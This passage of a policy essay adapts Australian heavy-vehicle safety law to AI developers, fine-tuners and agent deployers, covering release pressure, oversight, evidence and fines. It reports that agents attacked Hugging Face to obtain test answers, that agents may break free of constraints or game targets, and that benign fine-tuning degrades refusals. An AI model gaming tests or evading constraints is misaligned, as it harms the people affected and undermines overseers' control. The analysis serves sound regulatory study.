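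Under a safety duty, the prosecutor would need to show only that OpenAI had failed to take a reasonably practicable precaution, such as a properly isolated test environment or an alarm that someone responded to. The prosecutor would not need to show that OpenAI had misled anyone or interfered with a public right. OpenAI's point about other laboratories would be relevant to what the industry knew, but it would not be a complete defence, because a whole industry can neglect a practicable precaution. The limited damage at Hugging Face would also count for little if the court followed the De Paoli appeal and looked at the risk instead of the outcome.

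### Release dates as delivery deadlines

Bonta says OpenAI put "growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The Florida Attorney General makes a similar allegation in a civil complaint that also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025), seven private lawsuits in November 2025 alleged that OpenAI had released an earlier model, GPT-4o, too soon and despite internal warnings that it was psychologically manipulative.

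These are all allegations by people suing the company. An executive who is subject to the pressure provides better evidence that it exists. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives could drive a "race to the bottom" and make AI's risks more acute. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that companies racing for market share and investors' money could produce the worst outcomes, but adds that Anthropic is ahead in this race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself.

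A release date can push a model developer to cut safety work, much as a delivery deadline can push a truck driver to drive unsafely. If training finishes late and the date stays the same, the company has to save time on the remaining tasks, which usually include safety tests. But a leading AI developer usually sets its own date while watching its competitors, so it has less excuse than a small haulier whose deadlines are set by one big client.

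The primary duty could therefore deal with most release pressure without a special rule. Setting a release date is a business decision, like setting a delivery slot, and the company can nearly always postpone it. To justify not doing so, the company would have to show that the cost of delay was grossly disproportionate to the risk. Losing a few weeks' sales to a competitor would seldom be enough if the unfinished test concerned a serious danger. An executive duty like the HVNL's would also require the people who chose the date to verify that staff had carried out the tests.

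### Could investors or customers commit an offence?

The HVNL's ban on unsafe requests applies to any person, so in principle an AI version could cover investors. For example, an investor might agree to pay a developer $500 million only if it releases its next model by 31 March. If training ends on 10 March and the developer has a legal duty to follow its framework, which requires six weeks of testing, the earliest lawful release is 21 April, three weeks after the investor's deadline.

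If the investor has a seat on the board and has seen the testing plan, it ought to know that the developer cannot meet both requirements. The investor's condition is then like the furniture maker's order for a 900-kilometre delivery by 5 p.m. An ordinary shareholder who complains that the company is slow has not made that kind of demand. The offence would need this knowledge requirement because, without it, investors might avoid asking about safety and businesses might struggle to raise money.

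The ban also needs a fixed rule that the request would violate, like the speed limit in trucking. If an AI law required only what was reasonably practicable, the investor could argue that three weeks of testing would have been enough. The ban should extend to requests to shorten the testing plan merely to meet a date, because the investor could otherwise ask the developer to change its framework first and release the model afterwards.

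Large customers can apply the same pressure. A bank might demand a large discount for each week a model is late, or ask for a version without the checks that slow it down. Sometimes the investor, the customer and the compute provider are the same company. Cen and colleagues warn that investment can create financial dependence and conflicts of interest, and describe circular arrangements in which companies finance one another. A cloud company that invested in a developer would owe a provider's duty for the compute it rents out, and the ban on unsafe requests would cover its demands as an investor.

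A breach would be hard to prove, as it is in trucking, because developers have reason to protect their investors. Funding agreements may leave a better record than freight bookings, since lawyers put them in writing and large payments often depend on specified conditions.

California's SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal government entity, whereas under the HVNL no contract can reduce a party's duty. If an AI law combined California's exception with a ban on unsafe requests, a federal agency could ask a developer for something that a bank would commit an offence by requesting.

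## What the duty would ask of fine-tuners and agent deployers

A developer can test its model thoroughly and still not know how the model will behave after a customer fine-tunes it. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, such as old insurance claims and the decisions staff made on them. This adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, so that its answers look more like the examples. It can also change how the model does other things, including refusing dangerous requests, because the model uses largely the same parameters for them.

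### How harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards

A fine-tuner can damage these refusals without meaning to. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using only ordinary material such as general instructions, programming exercises, school mathematics problems and medical questions. They then sent each version a set of harmful requests. The compliance rate rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions.

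Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model, originally complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests. Versions trained on 1,600 general instructions or programming exercises complied with 34% to 59%. One of these versions began to explain how to rob a bank, a request that a version trained on 1,600 mathematics problems still refused.

The mathematics and medical questions rarely weakened refusals, but a fine-tuner could not safely rely on that and would have to test its own version. In another model, the mathematics problems raised compliance by 23 to 35 points. Even versions that differed only in the random numbers used during training could end up as much as 26 points apart. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training on the same mathematics problems, where Cao and colleagues found almost none. The two studies may have used different settings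 and tests.

*RefusalGuard* also presents a training method that preserved safety much better and still performed competitively on the mathematics. A court could treat such a method as an available remedy, although a small firm can hardly be expected to know every new research technique.

The harmful effect of training seems to lie in how the models respond. Cao and colleagues found that even the most compliant versions still had different internal activity for harmful and harmless requests, but refused fewer of the harmful ones. A fine-tuner therefore needs to look at its model's answers, since checking whether the model can label a request as harmful might not help. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, and the rates may differ for larger ones.

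Fine-tuning can change more than a model's refusals. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) reports a case where fine-tuning cut a model's rate of recommending urgent medical care from 29.0% to 10.8%. Testing whether that model refuses to help with a bank robbery would not have revealed the problem.

### The European one-third line

Although fine-tuners can change a model this much with very little computing, the European Union uses computing as its main guide to when they take on a developer's duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a business that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the line is:

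3 × 10^25 ÷ 3 = 10^25 operations

A customer who rented the 50,000 chips in the earlier example would need almost six days to do that much training. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. Here that would be less than 3 × 10^23 operations, so the threshold is more than 33 times what ordinary fine-tuning would use.

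The training that weakened Llama's refusals was far smaller still. A common estimate is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). If each example had 500 tokens, the total would be roughly:

6 × 8 billion parameters × 1,600 examples × 500 tokens ≈ 4 × 10^16 operations

A modifier that does not know and cannot estimate the original compute can use a fallback. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* puts it at a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. Even the lower fallback is more than 800,000 times the figure above.

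The few businesses that cross the threshold need only document their own changes and the new training data. The European Commission wants most developers to be able to build on existing models without an excessive burden, and it would be unreasonable to require a firm that adjusts a model's tone to document a training run it had no part in.

The guidelines are not legally binding, and the one-third figure is a rule of thumb. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A fine-tuner that removed the safeguards from a very capable model might meet that test while using very little compute. But the Commission intends to base its enforcement on the guidelines, so such a firm would probably face little risk of enforcement for now.

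The rules on high-risk systems can apply to a fine-tuner no matter how much compute it uses. But *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) notes that retraining is not a substantial modification if the original provider planned for it in the first conformity assessment.

Another approach is to classify modifications by type. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a proposal by Hacker and Holweg that would treat minor fine-tuning as insubstantial, and extensive fine-tuning or bypassing safeguards as substantial. This would cover someone who deliberately removed a model's refusals, but probably not a firm that weakened them by accident, because fine-tuning on 1,600 harmless examples looks minor.

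A duty scaled to influence would close most of this gap. The software firm that fine-tunes the claims agent would owe the duty no matter how little compute it used. This fits the conclusion of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that training compute predicts risk poorly, partly because it doesn't reflect how people distribute and use a model.

### Reasonable steps for a fine-tuner

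The software firm should start with its data. If it had asked the insurer how staff decided the claims in the files, it could have discovered the old orders to close cases quickly. The insurer's present managers may not know, but a clerk from that time probably would. A phone call takes very little effort compared with the harm from thousands of wrong refusals.

Next, the firm should run the same test on the original and fine-tuned models and compare the results. A standard set of dangerous requests is a sensible part of the test, but it may not be the most important part for an agent that only reads insurance claims. The firm should also include long policies, valid claims that look unusual, and claimants who try to talk the agent into paying.

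A fine-tuner should decide before the test what result would be good enough, because a firm that has already promised a delivery date will be tempted to accept whatever result it gets. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* cites nonbinding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, which recommends that a company record, but not implement, a modification that fails its acceptance criteria. A fine-tuner could reasonably do the same.

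The firm should repeat the test whenever it retrains the model. If chance alone can move the result by 26 points, a good result for the March version is weak evidence of how the June version would do, even if the firm followed the same procedure both times.

The firm should tell the insurer what it changed, what it tested and what it assumed. If its tests assumed that a clerk would check every refusal, the insurer needs to know that before it reassigns the clerk. The firm also depends on the developer for information about faults in the original model, so it should ask for it and keep the reply.

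### The cost to small firms and volunteers

*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* found that a full audit took minutes to hours of computing for the methods it studied. It concluded that access to the model and the training process matters more than the cost of computing. Staff time probably costs more than computing, since somebody has to write the insurance cases and read the answers. A firm that can afford to collect and clean thousands of claim files can probably afford this too. A two-person company that adjusts a model for a local club may not be able to afford it, but it can run a ready-made test.

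The developer can sometimes do part of the work. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which a firm uploads its data to the developer's platform, and the developer fine-tunes the model, hosts the result, and charges for both. The developer could therefore run a standard before-and-after test on every customer's version, far more cheaply than a thousand small customers could each design their own. The developer would still know too little about insurance to write the unusual claims.

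Volunteers who publish altered open-weight models don't have that help. The earlier proposal would exempt their private experiments and give them a modest duty when they publish. They could meet that duty by running a free standard test, publishing the results with the model, and warning people if they later discover a serious fault. Websites that host models could build the test into the upload page.

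Even this might discourage some volunteers, who would not want to risk a criminal charge over a test they misunderstood. Their projects are useful, for instance to researchers who study how models fail. A drafter could reduce the risk by letting volunteers rely on a code of practice and by requiring the regulator to send an improvement notice before prosecuting anyone for an honest mistake.

Someone who deliberately removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result anonymously from abroad will probably ignore the duty. It would mainly affect identifiable businesses and volunteers, and most of the harm it could prevent is accidental. There is also a risk that large customers will each send small suppliers a different questionnaire, as they did in trucking. With a single standard test, small firms could send every customer the same answer.

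### The choices a deployer makes

The insurer decides what the model can do to a claimant, even though it cannot retrain the model. For each of its main choices, there is a reasonable step it could take.

| Choice | Reasonable step | Example for the claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Define which cases the agent may handle and which it must pass to a person | Small motor claims, but none involving an injury |
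| Tools | Connect only the tools and other agents that the task needs | The claims database, but not the staff email system |
| Permissions | Limit what the agent can do without approval, both each time and in total | A$2,000 per claim and A$50,000 per day |
| Supervision | Have trained people check its decisions, with the time and authority to overrule it | All large refusals and 50 others a week, chosen at random |
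| Logging | Record what the agent did, what it relied on and who changed its settings | Every refusal, with the documents the agent opened |
| Power to stop | Be able to stop the agent quickly and carry on without it | A switch that sends all claims back to clerks |

These steps are inferred from the trucking duty and how agents work. Most cost little if the insurer takes them before it starts using the agent.

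The limit on total payments matters because an agent can repeat a mistake very quickly. With only a limit of A$2,000 per claim, 500 wrong payments in a night could cost A$1 million. A daily limit of A$50,000 would stop the agent after 25 maximum payments. But a spending limit doesn't help claimants whom the agent wrongly refuses, so the insurer also needs an alarm for sudden increases in refusals.

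Supervision is the most expensive step. Suppose the agent refuses 400 claims a week and a clerk needs ten minutes to check each one properly. That takes about 67 hours, or nearly two full-time clerks. Checking 50 at random takes just over eight hours. If 5% of all refusals are wrong, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is approximately:

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

If only 1% are wrong, the chance of finding one falls to about 39% a week. Random checks therefore work well for common faults but can miss rare ones, so the insurer should also check every refusal that could cause someone serious hardship.

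A clerk who always agrees with the agent provides no protection. Reed and colleagues warn that people who approve an AI system's recommendations may stop exercising independent judgement, and they expect the business to prevent this through training and procedures. The insurer could occasionally add a refusal it knows to be wrong to see whether the clerk notices. It should also ensure that clerks don't lose a bonus for overruling the agent.

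One round of testing before launch is not enough, because an agent's behaviour can drift as it deals with more people and new information, and it may behave differently in a new place. In the vending machine experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues describe, Anthropic improved the model and the oversight tools after a poor first attempt, and results in its own offices got much better. The same system then lost money at the *Wall Street Journal*. The insurer should therefore start with a few hundred real claims under full supervision, even if the software firm's tests went well.

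A deployer can also make an agent more capable without training it, for example by allowing it more computing time for each task. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that every compute-based regime it examined bases its obligations only on training compute, not on the compute used to run a model. Under a general duty, a deployer that greatly increased an agent's computing time would have to consider whether its old tests still applied.

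The power to stop an agent is of little use if nobody else can do its work. An insurer that dismissed all its claims staff could say that stopping the agent was impracticable because sick people would have gone unpaid. An AI law should not accept that excuse, just as the HVNL gives no relief to a party that signs away its influence. A small business needs much less backup. A florist whose agent answers customers' emails can switch it off and reply to them personally.

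### Targets that leave room only for shortcuts

A deployer's targets can push an agent towards unsafe shortcuts, much as a delivery schedule can push a driver to speed. An agent chooses its own means, so Reed and colleagues warn that it may put the user's aims ahead of customers' interests, or break free of constraints that get in its way. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have done something like this to get the answers to a test.

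Suppose the insurer tells its agent to close 95% of claims within 24 hours. It receives 1,000 claims a week, and 200 of them need a doctor's report that takes at least three days to arrive. The target allows only 50 claims to stay open past the deadline, so the agent has to close 150 without the report:

200 − 50 = 150 claims

The agent could pay every claim or refuse every claim. If the insurer has also told it to keep costs down, refusing them all is the obvious way to meet both targets. Nobody has told the agent to treat claimants unfairly, just as the furniture maker with the 900-kilometre delivery never told the driver to speed. But the insurer has both figures in its own records and should see the problem.

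A sensible deployer would count only the claims the agent can properly close in a day, and measure wrong refusals as well as speed. It would also let the agent report that it cannot meet a target, and assign someone to read those reports. Before changing a target, it could run the agent on old claims to see which decisions change.

An outright ban on speed targets would be excessive, because not every ambitious target is dangerous. An agent does not tire, so a deadline that would exhaust a clerk may be easy for it. The evidence also shows only that agents sometimes take harmful shortcuts, not how often ordinary business targets cause them. The law could instead forbid a target only if the deployer knows, or ought to know, that the agent cannot meet it without breaking a rule that protects other people.

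The trucking offence as worded would not achieve this, because section 26E forbids unsafe requests to a driver or a party in the chain, and an AI agent is neither.

### The missing driver

The main difference between the two fields is that a truck driver has legal duties and an AI agent does not. The driver can refuse an impossible job, report the customer, lose a licence or go to prison. The agent has no money to pay a fine, though it may refuse a request because of how the developer trained it.

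The HVNL relies on the driver in several places. For example, a party must not encourage the driver to break the law. If an agent does the job, there may be no law for it to break, so simply replacing "driver" with "agent" would leave part of the duty without effect.

A business could be responsible for an AI agent in the way existing law makes it responsible for a person acting on its behalf, or for a machine. Neither comparison fully solves the problem. Reed and colleagues point out that responsibility in both cases depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions the business took. They also quote the Mills Review, a 2026 report for the UK's financial regulator, which warns that regulators may be unable to identify who was in fact responsible for a decision made with AI.

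Contract law has a simpler answer for some transactions. A United Nations model law on automated contracting, cited by Reed and colleagues, makes the user of an automated system responsible for the transactions the system makes, unless the other party knew or should have realised that the system was not acting as intended. This would help someone who accepted a settlement from the insurer's agent, but not someone whose claim the agent wrongly refused.

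A safety law could go further by adapting section 635 of the HVNL, which treats the acts of employees and agents as the company's own unless the company proves it exercised reasonable diligence. "Agent" in that section presumably means a person, so an AI law would have to mention software explicitly. The deployer, which usually has the records, would then have to show what it did to prevent the act.

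This would make it easier to hold the deployer responsible, but it would not replace the driver's ability to refuse. A tired driver knows they may be the last person able to prevent a crash. Somebody has to design that last check into an agent in advance, for instance by making it stop and call a clerk when a document is missing.

### Australia's planned law for automated vehicles

Australia is already drafting a law for driverless vehicles. The Department of Infrastructure's *Automated vehicles* explains that the planned Automated Vehicle Safety Law will make a company responsible for the automated driving system. The company will need certification, and a new regulator will oversee it. The National Transport Commission's *Making sure the Automated Driving System is safe* says the company will have to show that it has a presence in Australia, enough money, the ability to record and share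 data, and a safety management system.

The National Transport Commission's *Automated vehicle safety reforms* (2024) describes a general duty much like the one in the HVNL. A company must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its driving system operates safely for as long as the system is designed to last. It cannot transfer the duty, and its executives must exercise due diligence. More specific duties include preventing the system from operating when the company knows it is unsafe, installing safety updates and training users.

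Because there is no driver, the proposal requires the company to ensure that the system obeys traffic law "as if it were a driver", with exceptions for hazards and emergencies. An AI law could similarly require the insurer to ensure that its agent followed the rules that would apply to a human claims handler. The prosecutor could then compare the agent's conduct with a familiar standard.

The proposal's treatment of modifications is also useful for AI. A modification is "significant" if it changes how or when the system drives, regardless of the computing power used, and the company must get the regulator's authorisation before making it. Under a similar rule for fine-tuners, training on 1,600 examples could be significant if it changed how an agent treated people. But a software firm may not know what its training will change until it has tried it, and asking permission each time would be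 slow. It would make more sense to require a test before release for most agents and reserve authorisation for the most dangerous uses.

The National Transport Commission also asked whether repairers, maintainers and modifiers should have safety duties, because they could make mistakes even if the responsible company had chosen them carefully. It cited the chain of responsibility in heavy vehicle law as one precedent for sharing duties. So Australian policymakers have already considered making one company responsible for an automated system while also placing duties on others who alter it, although only for vehicles.

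An automated truck would come under both laws. The new regulator would oversee the driving system, while the HVNL would continue to apply to operators, consignors and the other parties. If the company responsible for the driving system also operated the truck, it would owe a duty under each law.

A general AI agent fits this approach less well. A driving system does one kind of job, and its designers specify the roads, weather and times of day in which it can work. The same language model may settle claims in one business and write software in another. It is also less obvious which company should be certified, because the developer controls the model while the insurer controls what the agent may do. Certification might suit an agent with a narrow, dangerous job, such as controlling equipment at a chemical plant, but it would be excessive for the florist.

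The idea of limiting where a system can operate is easier to borrow. The insurer could limit its agent to motor claims under A$2,000 with no injury and complete documents. Anything else would go to a clerk. The vehicle proposal also makes the company responsible for the handover when the system returns control to a human driver. Handovers matter for claims too, because a clerk who receives 300 difficult cases late on a Friday can't review them properly.

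The law is running late. In February 2022 the Infrastructure and Transport Ministers' Meeting expected it to start by 2026 (*16th ITMM communique*, 2022). The Department of Infrastructure is still developing it, and current Australian law does not allow automated vehicles in general use on public roads. Information Age's *Tesla wants Australian robotaxi trials in 2027* (2026) reports that Tesla, which wants faster progress, told a parliamentary inquiry in an October submission that the law was expected in 2029. The law's details may change before then, and there will be no prosecutions to learn from for years.

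### Who could have foreseen the harm

Making a company responsible for an agent does not settle how much the company should have foreseen. If a claims agent develops a fault that nobody has seen before, each party may say it could not have known. The legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor approach this problem through systems theory in a 2025 article that Reed and colleagues cite. Safety engineers who use systems theory look for the causes of an accident in how people, software and controls interact, as well as in the failure of a single part.

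On this view, as in Blycha and colleagues' argument about negligence, a party does not have to predict the exact fault. Each party here can foresee a different part of the same harm. The insurer may not know about the old orders, but it knows that software makes mistakes, that the clerk catches some of them, and that fewer will be caught after the clerk moves to other work. The software firm knows that old decisions can reflect bad habits, and the developer knows that further training can change its model in unexpected ways.

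*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes how this can happen with a workplace support chatbot. An employee writes about feeling overwhelmed. One component retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another classifies the situation as a mental health crisis, and a third writes a response. The employer ends up with a formal report about a moment of ordinary stress. Each component may have done roughly what its maker intended, so testing them separately could easily have missed the problem.

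Neumann and Singh want audits to examine these interactions as well as the separate components. A reasonable step for a deployer would be to test the whole system, from the first message to the final decision, on extreme cases and a few ordinary ones. The employer could have found the fault by typing a mild complaint into its own chatbot. A supplier that never sees the finished system could not have run that test, but it could have warned the employer that the crisis detector often raised false alarms.

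This approach is dangerous because almost any harm looks foreseeable afterwards if it is described generally enough. "Something could go wrong when components interact" is true of every complicated system, so it would be unfair to convict anyone on that basis. Reed and colleagues also cite Fraser and Suzor for the point that a responsible party must both know of a risk and be able to control it. A prosecutor should therefore have to identify a particular warning sign and a particular precaution that the party could have taken.

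For the claims agent, one such precaution is for each company to notify the other before making changes. The insurer could tell the software firm before moving the clerk, and the firm would then have to say whether its tests had assumed a human check. The firm could send a similar notice before changing its training data. Each notice might take an hour to write. If both companies had sent these notices, tested the agent properly and still missed the fault, they might well have met their duties. The claimant would then have to seek the money through contract law or a complaints procedure.

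## How a regulator could investigate and prove a breach

A prosecutor would need an email, a staff roster or a witness to show that the insurer moved its clerk without telling the software firm. Trucking investigators have the same difficulty proving office decisions, but for events on the road they often have several records of the same trip, from scales, cameras and drivers' diaries.

| Trucking evidence | Nearest AI counterpart today | What a new law would have to add |
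|---|---|---|
| Weighbridges | Standard tests of models; compute providers' billing records | Tests and limits that a court would accept |
| Average-speed cameras | Records at the banks, websites and other businesses an agent deals with | A way to match each action to a particular agent |
| Work diaries | Agent logs, training records and test results, which many companies keep by choice | A duty to keep them complete and unaltered for several years |
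| Notices to produce documents | Subpoenas from consumer protection agencies and state attorneys general | A similar power for an AI safety regulator |
| Confidential reporting line | Incident reports from the largest developers, and legal protection for some of their safety staff | Incident reports from fine-tuners and deployers, and protection for their staff and suppliers |

### Checking one record against another

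Officers can use a weighbridge, including one the regulator doesn't own, to compare a truck's weight with its legal limit. In January 2024, a truck carrying dead turkeys and dirt was too heavy for the scale at a waste centre in Taree, New South Wales. Someone flagged down NHVR officers, who weighed the truck at 138% of its limit.

Even scales can be wrong, so officers subtract an allowance from the reading. In a case from April 2026, NHVR treated a front axle that weighed 8.2 tonnes as weighing 7.9, still far above its limit of 6.5. Defendants also dispute measurements. The company whose trailer was 20 centimetres too wide argued unsuccessfully that the officers had measured between two points that were not directly opposite each other. An AI test would need a much larger allowance than a scale, since Cao and colleagues found that chance alone could move a model's result by 26 percentage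 points. A regulator would probably have to run each test many times and publish its margin of error in advance.

Average-speed cameras photograph the same truck at two places. If it arrives sooner than a lawful trip would allow, the driver has probably sped or skipped a rest. A single sighting can also expose a false diary. One driver's diary recorded leaving Blaxland at 6:00 a.m., but officers stopped the truck at Mount Boyce at 6:19. To get there in that time, the driver would have had to average more than 162 km/h. Another driver claimed to be resting when a weighbridge docket recorded the driver at work.

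Officers can catch a false entry in a driver's diary by comparing it with a record that somebody else keeps. An AI agent's log needs the same kind of check, because it may be incomplete or staff may edit it. If the agent paid an invoice, for example, the bank has its own record of the amount, the account and the time, which an investigator could compare with the log.

Unlike heavy vehicles, AI agents have no number plates. Blycha and colleagues point out that current technical systems can show that an agent exists and had permission to use a tool, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose an independent register that would tie each agent to a legally responsible person or company. They also believe that staff in most organisations use agents without approval and that directors often don't know. A regulator may therefore need a list of a company's agents before it can request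 their logs.

Logs are useful only if they still exist when the regulator asks for them. *Facing prosecution under the Heavy Vehicle National Law* (Niumeitolu, 2020) says that prosecutors have two years, and sometimes three, to start a case for certain weight, size and loading offences. The EU's AI Act will require companies to keep high-risk systems' logs for at least six months, once its postponed rules on those systems begin. That is too short for a fault that nobody notices for a year. Keeping everything for five years would create a privacy risk, because an insurer's logs may contain medical records. A reasonable compromise would be to keep an agent's settings, actions and test results for five years and to delete most personal details much sooner, unless the regulator has opened an investigation.

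### Companies that don't answer

NHVR usually begins an investigation with a notice to produce documents, as Niumeitolu explains. NHVR may request the times a truck entered and left a site, or copies of the transport documents and the messages between the haulier and the other parties. The documents often settle NHVR's concerns.

Some companies ignore the notice. Of the 23 New South Wales cases in NHVR's published outcomes from January to 4 August 2026, seven are for unanswered notices. All seven began when average-speed cameras detected a truck that had arrived too soon. NHVR asked the company for records that would identify the driver or show the hours worked, and received nothing. The courts imposed fines of A$10,000 to A$20,000, but NHVR still lacked the diaries it needed to find out whether the drivers were exhausted.

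Fines did not always change a company's behaviour. One company paid A$2,500 in March 2026 and was fined A$16,000 for the same offence in June. In September 2025 a court fined a company with twelve trucks A$20,000 and ordered a 12-month suspension of registration. In July 2026 what appears to be the same company was fined another A$20,000, and the court remarked that "nothing has worked with this accused".

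A company may also save money by ignoring a notice to produce documents. Mondaq's *Heavy Vehicle National Law proceed with caution responding to notices to produce* says that ignoring a notice without a reasonable excuse is an offence, with a maximum fine for a company of A$33,700 or A$56,050, depending on the section. Those figures are out of date, but the current ones are presumably still far below the A$4.2 million maximum for a category 1 offence. A company whose records would prove recklessness therefore has a strong reason to withhold them.

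An AI law could fine an agent's owner for each day they withhold its records. A court could also suspend the agent, much as it can suspend a truck's registration, because nobody can check whether an agent is safe without its log. A harsher rule would let the court assume that the withheld log would have supported the regulator's case. That seems fair when the court is deciding whether to stop an agent, but not when it is deciding whether to send someone to prison.

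### Witnesses and protected disclosure

An investigator who knows what to ask for is harder to stall, and often learns this from somebody inside the business. NHVR's confidential line is one source, though only about 22% of its 1,199 reports in 2024–25 led to further investigation. When the line opened in 2018, the transport minister, Michael McCormack, promised to protect the caller's identity "throughout all stages of the process", according to Fully Loaded's *Confidential truck safety breach hotline opens*.

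Protected disclosure makes it unlawful to punish the person who reported the problem, so it goes further than secrecy. California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. An engineer who saw a developer skip a safety test would probably be protected, but a tester at the software firm or a clerk at the insurer would not.

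An AI law should protect suppliers as well as employees who report breaches. A two-person software firm that reports its only large customer could lose the contract, just as an employee could lose a job. The regulator would still need to check reports against records, since competitors and angry former employees can also make them. The most useful tips would identify a particular model version, test or meeting.

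### An invented case: A$4 million in three days

The following incident is invented. A freight broker finds trucks for businesses with goods to send, collects their payments and passes the money on to the hauliers. It uses an AI agent to read the hauliers' invoices and pay them.

A software firm made the agent by fine-tuning a developer's model on five years of the broker's emails. The firm trained and ran the agent on chips rented from a compute provider. The emails showed the broker's staff promptly updating the account whenever a haulier sent new bank details. Staff had always phoned the haulier first, but the emails didn't mention the calls, so the agent learned to change bank details on request.

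In December the broker raises the agent's spending limit from A$250,000 to A$2 million a day, so that it can pay the end-of-year invoices on time. Late on a Friday, fraudsters pretending to be 40 different hauliers email new bank details. Over the next three days the agent sends them 800 payments averaging A$5,000:

800 × A$5,000 = A$4 million

Under the old limit, it could have paid out at most A$750,000 in that time. Two hauliers phone on Saturday to ask where their money is, but nobody at the broker listens to the messages until Tuesday.

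The broker still owes the real hauliers A$4 million and has only A$3 million left, so part of the loss falls on people who had no say in using the agent. If the broker could easily cover the loss, contract law would probably be enough.

The investigator would start with the bank's records, which the broker could not have altered, and compare them with the agent's log. The log should show which emails the agent opened and when it changed each account. The settings history should show who raised the limit. The investigator would then send notices to the other three companies.

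| Party | What it knew | What it could have done | Records that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute provider | The chips were working normally and nobody had complained | Almost nothing beforehand; keep its records afterwards | Billing and access records, including when the software firm last changed its files |
| Model developer | Since March, that fine-tuned versions of its model often stopped asking for confirmation | Email every customer, instead of only posting a note on its website | Test results, fault reports, list of customers it warned |
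| Fine-tuner | The agent could change bank details, but not that staff had always phoned first | Ask the staff how they checked; test the agent with a false request | Training data, test results, messages to and from the broker |
| Deployer | Staff used to phone first; the limit was now eight times higher; nobody was on duty at the weekend | Keep the phone calls and the old limit; have somebody able to stop the agent | Agent log, settings history, staff rosters, voicemail |

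### A charge, a notice or an undertaking

The broker is the strongest candidate for a charge. It knew about the phone calls and dropped them when it gave the work to the agent. At five minutes each, calls to 40 hauliers would have taken:

40 × 5 minutes = 3 hours 20 minutes

No court would find that grossly disproportionate to the risk of losing millions of dollars. The charge would probably be the equivalent of category 2. Category 1 would require evidence of recklessness, such as an email showing that the finance director raised the limit despite a colleague's warning about fraud. The finance director could also face a personal charge for failing to exercise due diligence.

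Blaming the agent would not help the broker. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian decision rejecting Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Blaming the fraudsters would not be enough either, because false changes of bank details are a well-known trick.

The software firm probably broke its duty too, because a test with a single fake email would have revealed the fault. But its other customers may be using similar agents, and a prosecution could take years. The regulator would do better to accept an enforceable undertaking in which the firm promised to warn those customers within a day, test their agents within a month and give the regulator the results. If the firm had hidden a failed test, the regulator should prosecute it instead.

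An improvement notice could require the developer to warn every customer directly by a set date. That may be enough if the developer only posted a note because somebody forgot to send the emails, but a charge would be justified if a manager decided not to send them because they might hurt sales. The compute provider did nothing wrong and would only have to answer its notice.

This result looks like the usual pattern in trucking, where the business closest to the harm becomes the defendant. A small change to the facts would alter it. If the broker had asked whether the agent confirmed new bank details by phone, and the software firm had said yes without checking, the software firm would be the better defendant. The broker might then have a good defence on that point, but it would still have to explain the higher limit and the empty office.

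### Fines in minutes of revenue

The fines in Australian heavy vehicle law could ruin the broker but would hardly affect a leading developer. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). The quarter had 92 days, so the company took in:

$17 billion ÷ (92 × 24 × 60) ≈ $128,000 a minute

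The highest company fine under the HVNL is A$4,230,550, or about US$2.96 million if an Australian dollar is worth 70 US cents. Anthropic took in that much every 23 minutes. The table shows the same calculation for other penalties.

| Maximum penalty for a company | Anthropic revenue, at the 2026 third-quarter rate |
|---|---|
| HVNL category 3 | 4 minutes |
| California's SB 53, one violation | 8 minutes |
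| HVNL category 2 | 12 minutes |
| HVNL category 1 | 23 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act, one later violation | 23 minutes |
| 3% of a year's turnover, as in the EU's rules for general-purpose models | 11 days |

This comparison uses revenue, not profit, and Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter. A company can also face several charges, but 37 maximum category 1 fines, one for each charge the Queensland trucking operator faced, would equal only about 14 hours of Anthropic's revenue. A single maximum fine would equal about ten months' revenue for a haulier that takes in A$5 million a year.

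A fine tied to turnover avoids this problem, because 3% of annual turnover is about 11 days' revenue for any company. But the EU's rules use turnover from the previous financial year, which can be far below current revenue when a company is growing fast. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. A full year at that rate would be $5.6 billion, and 3% of that is $168 million, or about 22 hours of revenue at the 2026 rate. A law for such a fast-growing industry should use the latest four quarters.

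Turnover is also a poor measure for some deployers. A supermarket with billions in grocery sales might use one small agent to answer emails, and a maximum fine of 3% of its turnover would be far too high for a fault in that agent. A lower percentage for deployers would help. For a new developer with plenty of investors' money but no sales, any percentage of turnover would be zero, so the law also needs a fixed floor for the maximum fine, like the EU's €15 million.

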